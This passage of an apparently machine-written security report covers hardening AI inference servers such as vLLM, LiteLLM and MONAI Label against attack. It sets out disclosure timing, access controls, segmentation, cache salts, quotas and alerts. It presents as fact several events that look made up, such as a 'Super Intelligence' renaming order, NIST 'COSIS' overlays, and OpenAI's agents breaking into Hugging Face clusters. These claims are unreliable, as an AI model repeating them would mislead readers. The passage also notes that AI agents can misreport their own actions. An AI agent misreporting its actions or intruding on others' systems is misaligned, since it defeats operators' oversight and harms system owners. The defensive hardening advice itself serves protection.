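Any flaw in the backlog could become a zero-day if an attacker finds it before the maintainers fix it. A private report doesn't help attackers unless it leaks, but they also have capable models, and the MONAI Label agents ran on a framework that anyone can download. Researchers can reduce the risk by reporting the most serious flaws first and sending a tested fix with each report, instead of handing maintainers thousands of findings at once.

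### Hacking contests with AI targets

Hacking contests produce far fewer reports, but each comes with a working attack, so maintainers know the flaw is real. Pwn2Own's targets have included AI infrastructure such as NVIDIA's Triton server and container toolkit. The organisers pass the details of each attack to the software's maintainers, who get time to prepare a fix before publication.

Flaws that researchers demonstrate at contests are commonly called zero-days because no fix exists at the time. The term doesn't fit well, since the researchers have permission to attack the contest's own machine. The maintainers have a chance to release a fix before any owner's system is attacked, unless someone else has found the same flaw.

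Contests cover only the targets that organisers choose, which tend to be widely used products. Organisers are unlikely to offer a prize for exploiting a specialised program like MONAI Label. A product may also go unexploited in a contest because the prize was too small to justify the effort.

### When to tell the public

Early disclosure lets owners protect themselves before a fix exists. Someone running a MONAI Label server who learned of the flaw in September could have blocked outside access to it that day. Amazon told the maintainers, and a government partner notified the targeted universities, but other owners had no public advisory until November 18, 69 days after Amazon found the Cairn server. At least one attacker already knew of the flaw, so secrecy protected these owners only from other attackers.

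The LMDeploy case is the best argument for waiting to publish details of a vulnerability. Plushcap's *CVE-2026-33626*, which summarises Sysdig's post, describes the attack as part of a trend in which attackers use detailed advisories. Defenders also need the details to search their logs and judge whether their own set-up is at risk. But an attacker needs only one person or AI agent to read the advisory, while every owner has to read it and then act.

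A possible compromise is to name the affected product and tell owners how to restrict access, but withhold details of the flaw until the fix is ready. This works better for complicated flaws than for simple ones. The agents found the MONAI Label flaw in minutes without a hint, so a warning that only named the product would have been enough for others to find it.

It therefore makes sense to base the timing of disclosure on whether attackers are already using the flaw. If they are, owners should be warned at once, even if there is no fix yet. If there is no sign of attacks, maintainers should keep the flaw private for a limited time, then publish the repair, the release and the advisory together. MONAI Label's maintainers instead published the repair a month before the advisory, which gave attentive attackers a clue to the flaw before owners were warned.

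## Standard hardening practice and what each measure stops

Hardening means setting up a system so that attackers have fewer ways in and can do less once inside. Owners can do most of it before anyone finds a particular flaw, which helps when a fix is slow to arrive, as MONAI Label's was. Hardening takes money or staff time, or slows the system, so the order in which an owner adopts the measures matters.

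### Official advice and one binding rule

In April 2024, the NSA and other security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations that run AI models from outside developers. Most of the advice is ordinary security practice: run the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, let only listed traffic through the firewall, require a login, keep logs and install updates. A few measures are more specific to AI, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model weights and having staff inspect an outside model in a separate area before using it. The agencies warned that some measures would not suit every organisation, and did not estimate how much each one reduces the risk.

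CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) introduced joint advice on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. The advice aims to keep that data accurate and free of tampering, so it addresses poisoned training data more than memory errors. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, another joint document divides an AI system's supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, and suggests what buyers should ask vendors about each.

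The US standards agency NIST is working on more detailed guidance, but most of it is unfinished. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which applies NIST's general security framework to AI, is a preliminary draft, and a fuller public draft was planned for 2026. NIST is also writing control overlays, which select and adapt security controls from its catalogue for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five, including one for language models. By late October 2026 the project had produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no finished overlay. The new title follows an executive order of September 29 that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

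In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on AI agents, and invited comments until December 18. The draft provides a useful common vocabulary, but it doesn't give operators specific configuration guidance, such as which ports to close.

The only binding rule on hardening is a directive on updates that CISA (2026) issued in June for federal civilian agencies. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* lists its four criteria for prioritizing updates: whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control the flaw would give them. The directive does not apply to contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with them, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).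 Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director urging everyone else to adopt similar rules.

Even a binding rule may be weakly enforced. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that an earlier directive set deadlines but did not penalise agencies that missed them. For private companies, all the guidance here is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

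The newest advice is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (November 30, 2026). CISA had responded to numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents, and concluded that the agents exploit the same kinds of flaws as before, but faster and against more targets. Its list therefore resembles the one from 2024: fewer exposed machines, quick software updates, limited permissions, divided networks and protected logs. CISA helped write both lists, so their agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation.

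### Login checks and the routes they miss

A login check can stop only the requests that pass through it, and vLLM's API key doesn't cover every route. Depending on the set-up, the unprotected routes include ones that pause the model, cancel other customers' requests or update the model's weights.

vLLM therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a program in front of the server that forwards only the requests its owner has listed. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* recommends the same arrangement for Intel's inference server, with the proxy also encrypting the traffic. A list of allowed routes is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because later versions and plug-ins can add new routes. The owner also has to keep outsiders away from vLLM's optional gRPC port, a separate interface for other programs that has neither a login nor encryption.

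The proxy usually adds only milliseconds to a response that takes seconds, but it is one more program to keep up to date. If it also holds provider keys, as LiteLLM does, a flaw in its login check can expose them. It is better to have a plain proxy without provider keys receive outside requests and pass them to the gateway behind it.

Authentication reduces the possible attackers from everyone on the internet to people with accounts, and it lets the operator limit or ban a particular customer. Limits and bans work less well on a free service, where someone who loses one account can open another. Authentication also does not stop a malicious customer who has a valid key. GRIEF's attacks used only valid requests, and an ordinary annotator's account was enough to exploit MONAI Label.

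If only local programs need a server, it can listen on 127.0.0.1, an address that other computers cannot reach. With vLLM this may not be enough, because PyTorch can open a port on every network interface even when the model runs on a single machine. The owner also needs a firewall that blocks every incoming port except the one customers use. Docker can route traffic around the host's firewall, so the firewall is worth testing from another network.

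### Segmentation and outbound rules

Segmentation divides a network into zones and permits only the connections each zone needs. On a network without zones, ten programs can make 10 × 9 = 90 one-way connections. If each program needs to contact only two others, segmentation can block 70 of those connections. An intruder who takes over one program can then directly attack only two others instead of nine.

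vLLM depends on such zones when it runs on several machines. The machines exchange unencrypted messages, and PyTorch accepts connections from anywhere without checking them. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for the sake of speed, so the network has to keep strangers away.

The main difficulty is finding out which 20 connections the programs need. If one is left out, the resulting failure looks like an outage and may not appear until a monthly job runs weeks later. Segmentation also fails if the zones share a powerful credential, as Hugging Face's clusters did.

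An outbound allow-list applies the same idea to connections that start inside the service. Once an inference server has its model, it rarely needs the internet. If the network blocks all unlisted destinations, an intruder's code cannot easily download mining software or send stolen keys to the intruder. The block also stops most forged requests. It applies to the address the server actually connects to, so the redirects and changed DNS records that got past MLflow's check would not help an attacker.

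A careless entry can undo much of an allowlist's protection. The example list of approved image sites in vLLM's documentation includes GitHub and Wikimedia's upload server, where strangers can publish files. OpenAI's agents sent much of their output through Hugging Face's own public datasets, and an allowlist that permitted those datasets would not have stopped that traffic. Redirects can also lead from an approved site to an internal address, and vLLM has a setting that refuses them.

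Allow-lists therefore suit a server that connects only to a few destinations its owner controls. They work poorly for a service that must fetch images from anywhere on the web. Such a service can instead fetch them in a separate program that can reach the public internet but no internal addresses.

### Credentials and the metadata service

Permissions usually matter more than expiry times, because an intruder who is still inside the system can renew a credential. To reduce permissions, an engineer can record which ones a program uses over a few weeks and remove the rest. This can remove a permission that a yearly task needs, and the task may fail long after the engineers have forgotten the change.

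On Ray clusters, the owner can give vLLM a list of environment variables not to copy to the workers. Any secret missing from the list still gets copied, so a new key is unprotected until someone adds it. vLLM also suggests using a secrets manager or a separate file, which is more dependable because it keeps the keys out of environment variables altogether.

Owners should require session tokens for the metadata service and block access from containers that don't need it. Amazon also lets owners limit how many network hops the reply containing the token can travel. With a limit of one, the reply reaches programs running directly on the machine but usually not those in a container with its own network. Containers that need cloud access must then get credentials another way, preferably through a separate account for each program. A container that uses the host's network directly can still receive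 the token despite the hop limit.

### Isolated workers and the cost to the GPU

An ordinary container relies on the host's kernel to open files and network connections. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, handles most of these requests, known as system calls, itself, which makes flaws in the host's kernel harder to reach. Running each worker in a small virtual machine isolates it more strongly, because each worker then has its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for this purpose, can start such a machine in a fraction of a second. gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, while each virtual machine needs some memory for its kernel.

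GPUs make isolation harder because every GPU program has to use NVIDIA's driver. gVisor passes permitted driver calls on to the host, so an attacker may still be able to reach a flaw in the driver. A virtual machine can have a whole GPU to itself with little loss of speed, but then nobody else can use the GPU when it is idle. If ten customers each need a tenth of a server that costs $30 an hour, sharing one server costs $30 an hour in total, while giving each customer a dedicated server costs $300.

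This objection is much weaker for image decoders and dataset parsers, which mostly run on the CPU. If a fresh isolated process adds 150 milliseconds to a 3-second request, the customer waits 5% longer, without losing any GPU time. Operators can therefore isolate their parsers even if they leave the GPU worker in an ordinary container. The trade-off applies again to tools such as NVIDIA's DALI, which can decode images on the GPU.

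### Separate caches on a shared server

vLLM does not isolate customers who share one server process, and recommends a separate instance for each customer who needs isolation. If that costs too much, a gateway can close some of the gaps.

One gap is the shared KV cache. Prompts with cached openings get faster replies, so reply times can reveal what other customers have sent. In research that vLLM cites, timing separated cached openings from new ones with an AUC of 0.99 for openings of only eight tokens. This means that, given a random cached opening and a random new one, timing correctly picked out the cached one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

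A cache salt is a secret value that vLLM mixes into the label of a request's first cache block, so that only requests with the same salt can share cached prompt openings. An attacker without the salt can then no longer get a fast reply by guessing the opening of another user's prompt. The salt has to be random, because an attacker could guess one based on a customer's name or account number.

Salting makes the server repeat work. On the 80-layer model from the earlier example, instructions of 2,000 tokens take up 625 MiB of cache. Without salting, 100 customers who use the same instructions can share one copy. With a separate salt for each customer, the server has to process the instructions 100 times and store 100 copies, which take up about 61 GiB.

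Pictures have a similar problem. A client can assign its own identifier to a picture so that vLLM doesn't have to examine the file again. If two customers use the same identifier for different pictures, vLLM uses the first one it received for both, so an attacker who guessed an identifier could ask questions about another customer's picture. A well-configured gateway sets the salts itself and makes the identifiers unique to each customer, instead of accepting the values that customers send.

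### Quotas, size limits and timeouts

A default limit can be far too high for a small service. vLLM lets one request ask for several answers, with a default maximum of 16,384. At 320 KiB of cache per token, that many answers of 1,000 tokens each would take up

16,384 × 1,000 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 5.4 terabytes.

vLLM suggests a maximum of 64 or 128 for public services. Even 128 such answers would need 39 GiB, almost a quarter of the 160 GiB in the earlier example. A chat service that displays one answer at a time could set the maximum to 1.

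Limits work better in combination because a file can contain false information about its size. vLLM rejects recordings longer than 600 seconds, but a false sample rate can make a recording seem shorter. For example, a two-hour recording at 16,000 samples a second contains 115.2 million samples. If the file lists twelve times the true rate, the recording appears to last only 600 seconds. vLLM still rejects it under a separate limit of about 268 million bytes, because the decoded samples need 461 million.

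Per-customer quotas should count tokens or computing time rather than requests, since a few very long requests can use up a server's capacity. These quotas may inconvenience legitimate heavy users, and someone with many accounts can get around them.

Timeouts are useful when it is hard to predict how much computation a request will need, as with complicated answer patterns. Operators can set the limit based on their own traffic. If 99.9% of legitimate requests finish within 40 seconds, a 60-second limit will cut off very few. The timeout has to stop the work as well as close the connection, or the server will go on computing an answer that nobody receives.

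### Inventories, fast updates and tampered packages

An owner can use an inventory to check whether a new advisory affects them, provided the inventory includes the compiled libraries inside the finished container. NSA also advises owners to follow hardware makers' notices about GPUs, processors and memory. GPUThor, for example, has no CVE number, so an owner who tracks only CVEs could miss it.

Updating quickly is also risky, because a new version may break the service or attackers may have tampered with it. Some companies wait a week before installing any new package, hoping others will notice problems first. For LMDeploy, a week's wait would have left a server exposed for 168 − 12.5 = 155.5 hours after the first recorded attack.

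It makes more sense to keep the waiting period for routine updates and make an exception for severe flaws in exposed software. The owner installs the fix for such a flaw on one machine, watches it for an hour, and then updates the rest. On a service with ten machines, a faulty update caught during that hour affects about a tenth of the capacity. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, can confirm that the other nine machines receive the same file, but not that the file is free of malicious code.

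The agencies' 2024 advice recommends preparing an automatic rollback to the last working version. This helps when an update goes wrong, but it also restores the flaw the update was meant to fix. The owner may then have to block the vulnerable route at the proxy until a working patch is ready.

### Fuzzing before release

Fuzzing suits developers of inference servers and companies that modify them. GRIEF found the SGLang crash after about two minutes, so even a short run before each release could be worthwhile. But a fuzzer designed to detect crashes won't catch a missing login check, and testing GPU code takes machines away from other work.

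A company that only configures vLLM would probably gain more from a few simple tests of its own service. It can send an oversized image, a link to an internal address and a request without an API key, and check that the service refuses each one. These tests take minutes and can run automatically after every update.

### Alerts on what intruders do

Intruders can easily change their tools, but they have to use a stolen key to benefit from it. Elastic therefore recommends alerts on outcomes, whichever program causes them:

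- A worker or web service starts a shell or a download tool.
- A program collects secrets from environment variables or credential files.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example from a new address.
- A new program contacts an unusual destination.

On Amazon's cloud, intruders who obtain a credential often start by requesting the identity of the account it belongs to. If a worker makes this request for the first time, the request is worth investigating.

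A narrow rule can be more useful than a broad one that is more accurate. Suppose a service writes 2 million log entries a day. A rule that wrongly flags one entry in 10,000 produces 200 false alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. A rule that examines only the day's 300 uses of credentials produces three false alarms, even if it wrongly flags one in 100.

CISA advises sending logs to a separate, protected system, since an intruder with root access can erase any logs stored on the machine itself. NSA recommends recording a model's inputs and outputs, but this creates a second store of customers' prompts, which can also become a target. A sensible compromise is to delete the prompts after a few days but keep times, addresses and account names for longer.

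AI agents complicate monitoring because they can misreport their own actions. CISA (2026) and partner agencies issued guidance on agents in May. According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends recording every change of identity or privilege and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

An alert also has to reach someone who is authorized to act on it, which did not happen at Hugging Face that Saturday. CISA advises choosing in advance who can carry out approved steps, such as disconnecting a server.

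The evidence on detection is thin. Elastic sells the software that its rules run on, and it used mock data based on public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion to demonstrate its tool for combining alerts. The tool could connect the stages of an attack that its makers already knew about, but this is little evidence of how often it would miss attacks or raise false alarms on a live service. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people, still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work.

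### The measures set against the flaws

In the table, P means the measure prevents the attack, L means it limits who can attack or how much damage follows, and a dash means it does little or nothing. "Unwanted file reads" covers path traversal and tricks like the one with HDF5 files.

| Measure | Memory overflow | Memory exhaustion | Interference between customers | Forged requests | Pickled messages | Malicious model files | Unwanted file reads |
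|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login on every route | L | L | – | L | L | – | L |
| Private binding and segmentation | L | L | – | L | L | L | – |
| Outbound allow-list | L | – | – | L | L | L | – |
| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | L | – | – | L | L | L | L |
| Metadata-service restrictions | L | – | – | L | L | L | – |
| Isolated workers | L | L | – | – | L | L | L |
| Cache salts | – | – | L | – | – | – | – |
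| Quotas, size limits and timeouts | – | L | L | – | – | – | – |
| Formats that cannot contain code | – | – | – | – | P | L | – |
| Updates, once a fix exists | P | P | P | P | P | L | P |
| Fuzzing before release | L | L | L | – | – | – | – |
| Outcome alerts | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |

Only two rows contain a P, and both involve changing the software. The other measures leave the flaw in place, so an owner needs several of them. Updates get only an L for model files because a pickled model can run code even when all the software works as intended. Safetensors also gets an L because it protects the weights but not the rest of the model's package.

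Seven of the twelve measures do little or nothing to stop one customer from interfering with another. Requiring a login does not help when the attacker is a customer, and a firewall cannot distinguish one customer's valid request from another's. Giving each customer separate servers protects against this interference better than any measure in the table, but it leaves some GPUs idle.

### Evidence from attacks that failed

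The support for most of these measures comes from expert judgement and an understanding of how the attacks work. Sometimes this is nearly conclusive. For example, a server cannot mishandle a request that never reaches it. For other measures, the best evidence comes from attacks that failed. One university's GPU server withstood the Cairn agents' attempts to guess a password. At Hugging Face, the allow-list for web addresses blocked the first attack, and the limited permissions on one set of credentials prevented an agent from using them to read the cluster's secrets.

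OpenAI's agents then found other ways in, so a control can work as intended without stopping the intrusion. These cases also lack a comparison group, so nobody can conclude from them how much segmentation, for instance, reduces the damage.

Tests of individual tools, such as RE-MOAT for model files, give more reliable numbers. Tests can also cast doubt on standard advice, as GPUThor did for error-correcting memory. The official lists would be more useful if they included such results.

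### One engineer and one week

A hypothetical company rents one virtual machine with a GPU. Customers send text and pictures, as uploads or links, to a LiteLLM gateway, which forwards them to vLLM on the same machine or to an outside provider. One engineer has 40 hours to make the service safer. The hours below are rough estimates.

| Order | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close unneeded ports, put a proxy in front and set a random master key | 5 |
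| 2 | Update the gateway, vLLM and the image libraries, then rebuild the containers | 4 |
| 3 | Replace the provider keys, set spending limits, reduce cloud permissions and restrict the metadata service | 6 |
| 4 | Turn off picture links, accept only JPEG and PNG, and set size limits and quotas | 5 |
| 5 | Block outgoing connections except to the provider and a few other addresses | 4 |
| 6 | Send logs to another system and set up three alerts | 6 |
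| 7 | Move picture decoding into an isolated worker | 8 |
| 8 | Rehearse cancelling the keys and rebuilding the machine | 2 |

Closing ports comes first because it takes little time and protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Attacks also start quickly, and the decoys received a malicious request within five hours. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of the LiteLLM intrusion, in which the attackers probably entered through an exposed gateway. The proxy has to stay open to customers, so updating the software behind it comes next.

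The engineer replaces the keys only after fixing the old flaws, so that intruders cannot use them to steal the new keys. If there is any sign of a break-in, the engineer should revoke the old keys at once and start again on a clean machine.

Turning off picture links takes minutes and removes the main route for forged requests, and most customers can upload a picture instead. It also simplifies the outbound rules, since the service no longer has to fetch pictures from arbitrary sites. The size limit matters because several pictures may arrive together. At vLLM's default maximum of about 179 million pixels per picture, 20 pictures would need 43 GB as 32-bit numbers, compared with 3.8 GB at a maximum of 16 million pixels.

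The three alerts go off when a provider key is used from a new address, when the gateway or vLLM starts a shell, and when an outgoing connection is blocked. The engineer can also add a decoy key that no program uses, so any attempt to use it strongly suggests an intruder. All these alerts should go to a phone that someone answers at weekends.

Isolated decoding comes late because it takes the longest and protects only one part of the service. Refusing unusual formats has already removed many risky decoders, and the alerts also cover stolen keys and flaws in vLLM itself. The isolated worker returns raw pixels, and a small program writes them to a new PNG file, so vLLM decodes only files that the company's own code has written.

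This order is a judgement, and another engineer might reasonably isolate the decoder before setting up alerts. The plan leaves out fuzzing, which would use up the week, and dedicated GPUs, which would use up the budget. If the customers compete with each other, the engineer should also add cache salts at the gateway. If they can upload their own models, isolation should come right after closing the ports, because the service then routinely runs strangers' code.
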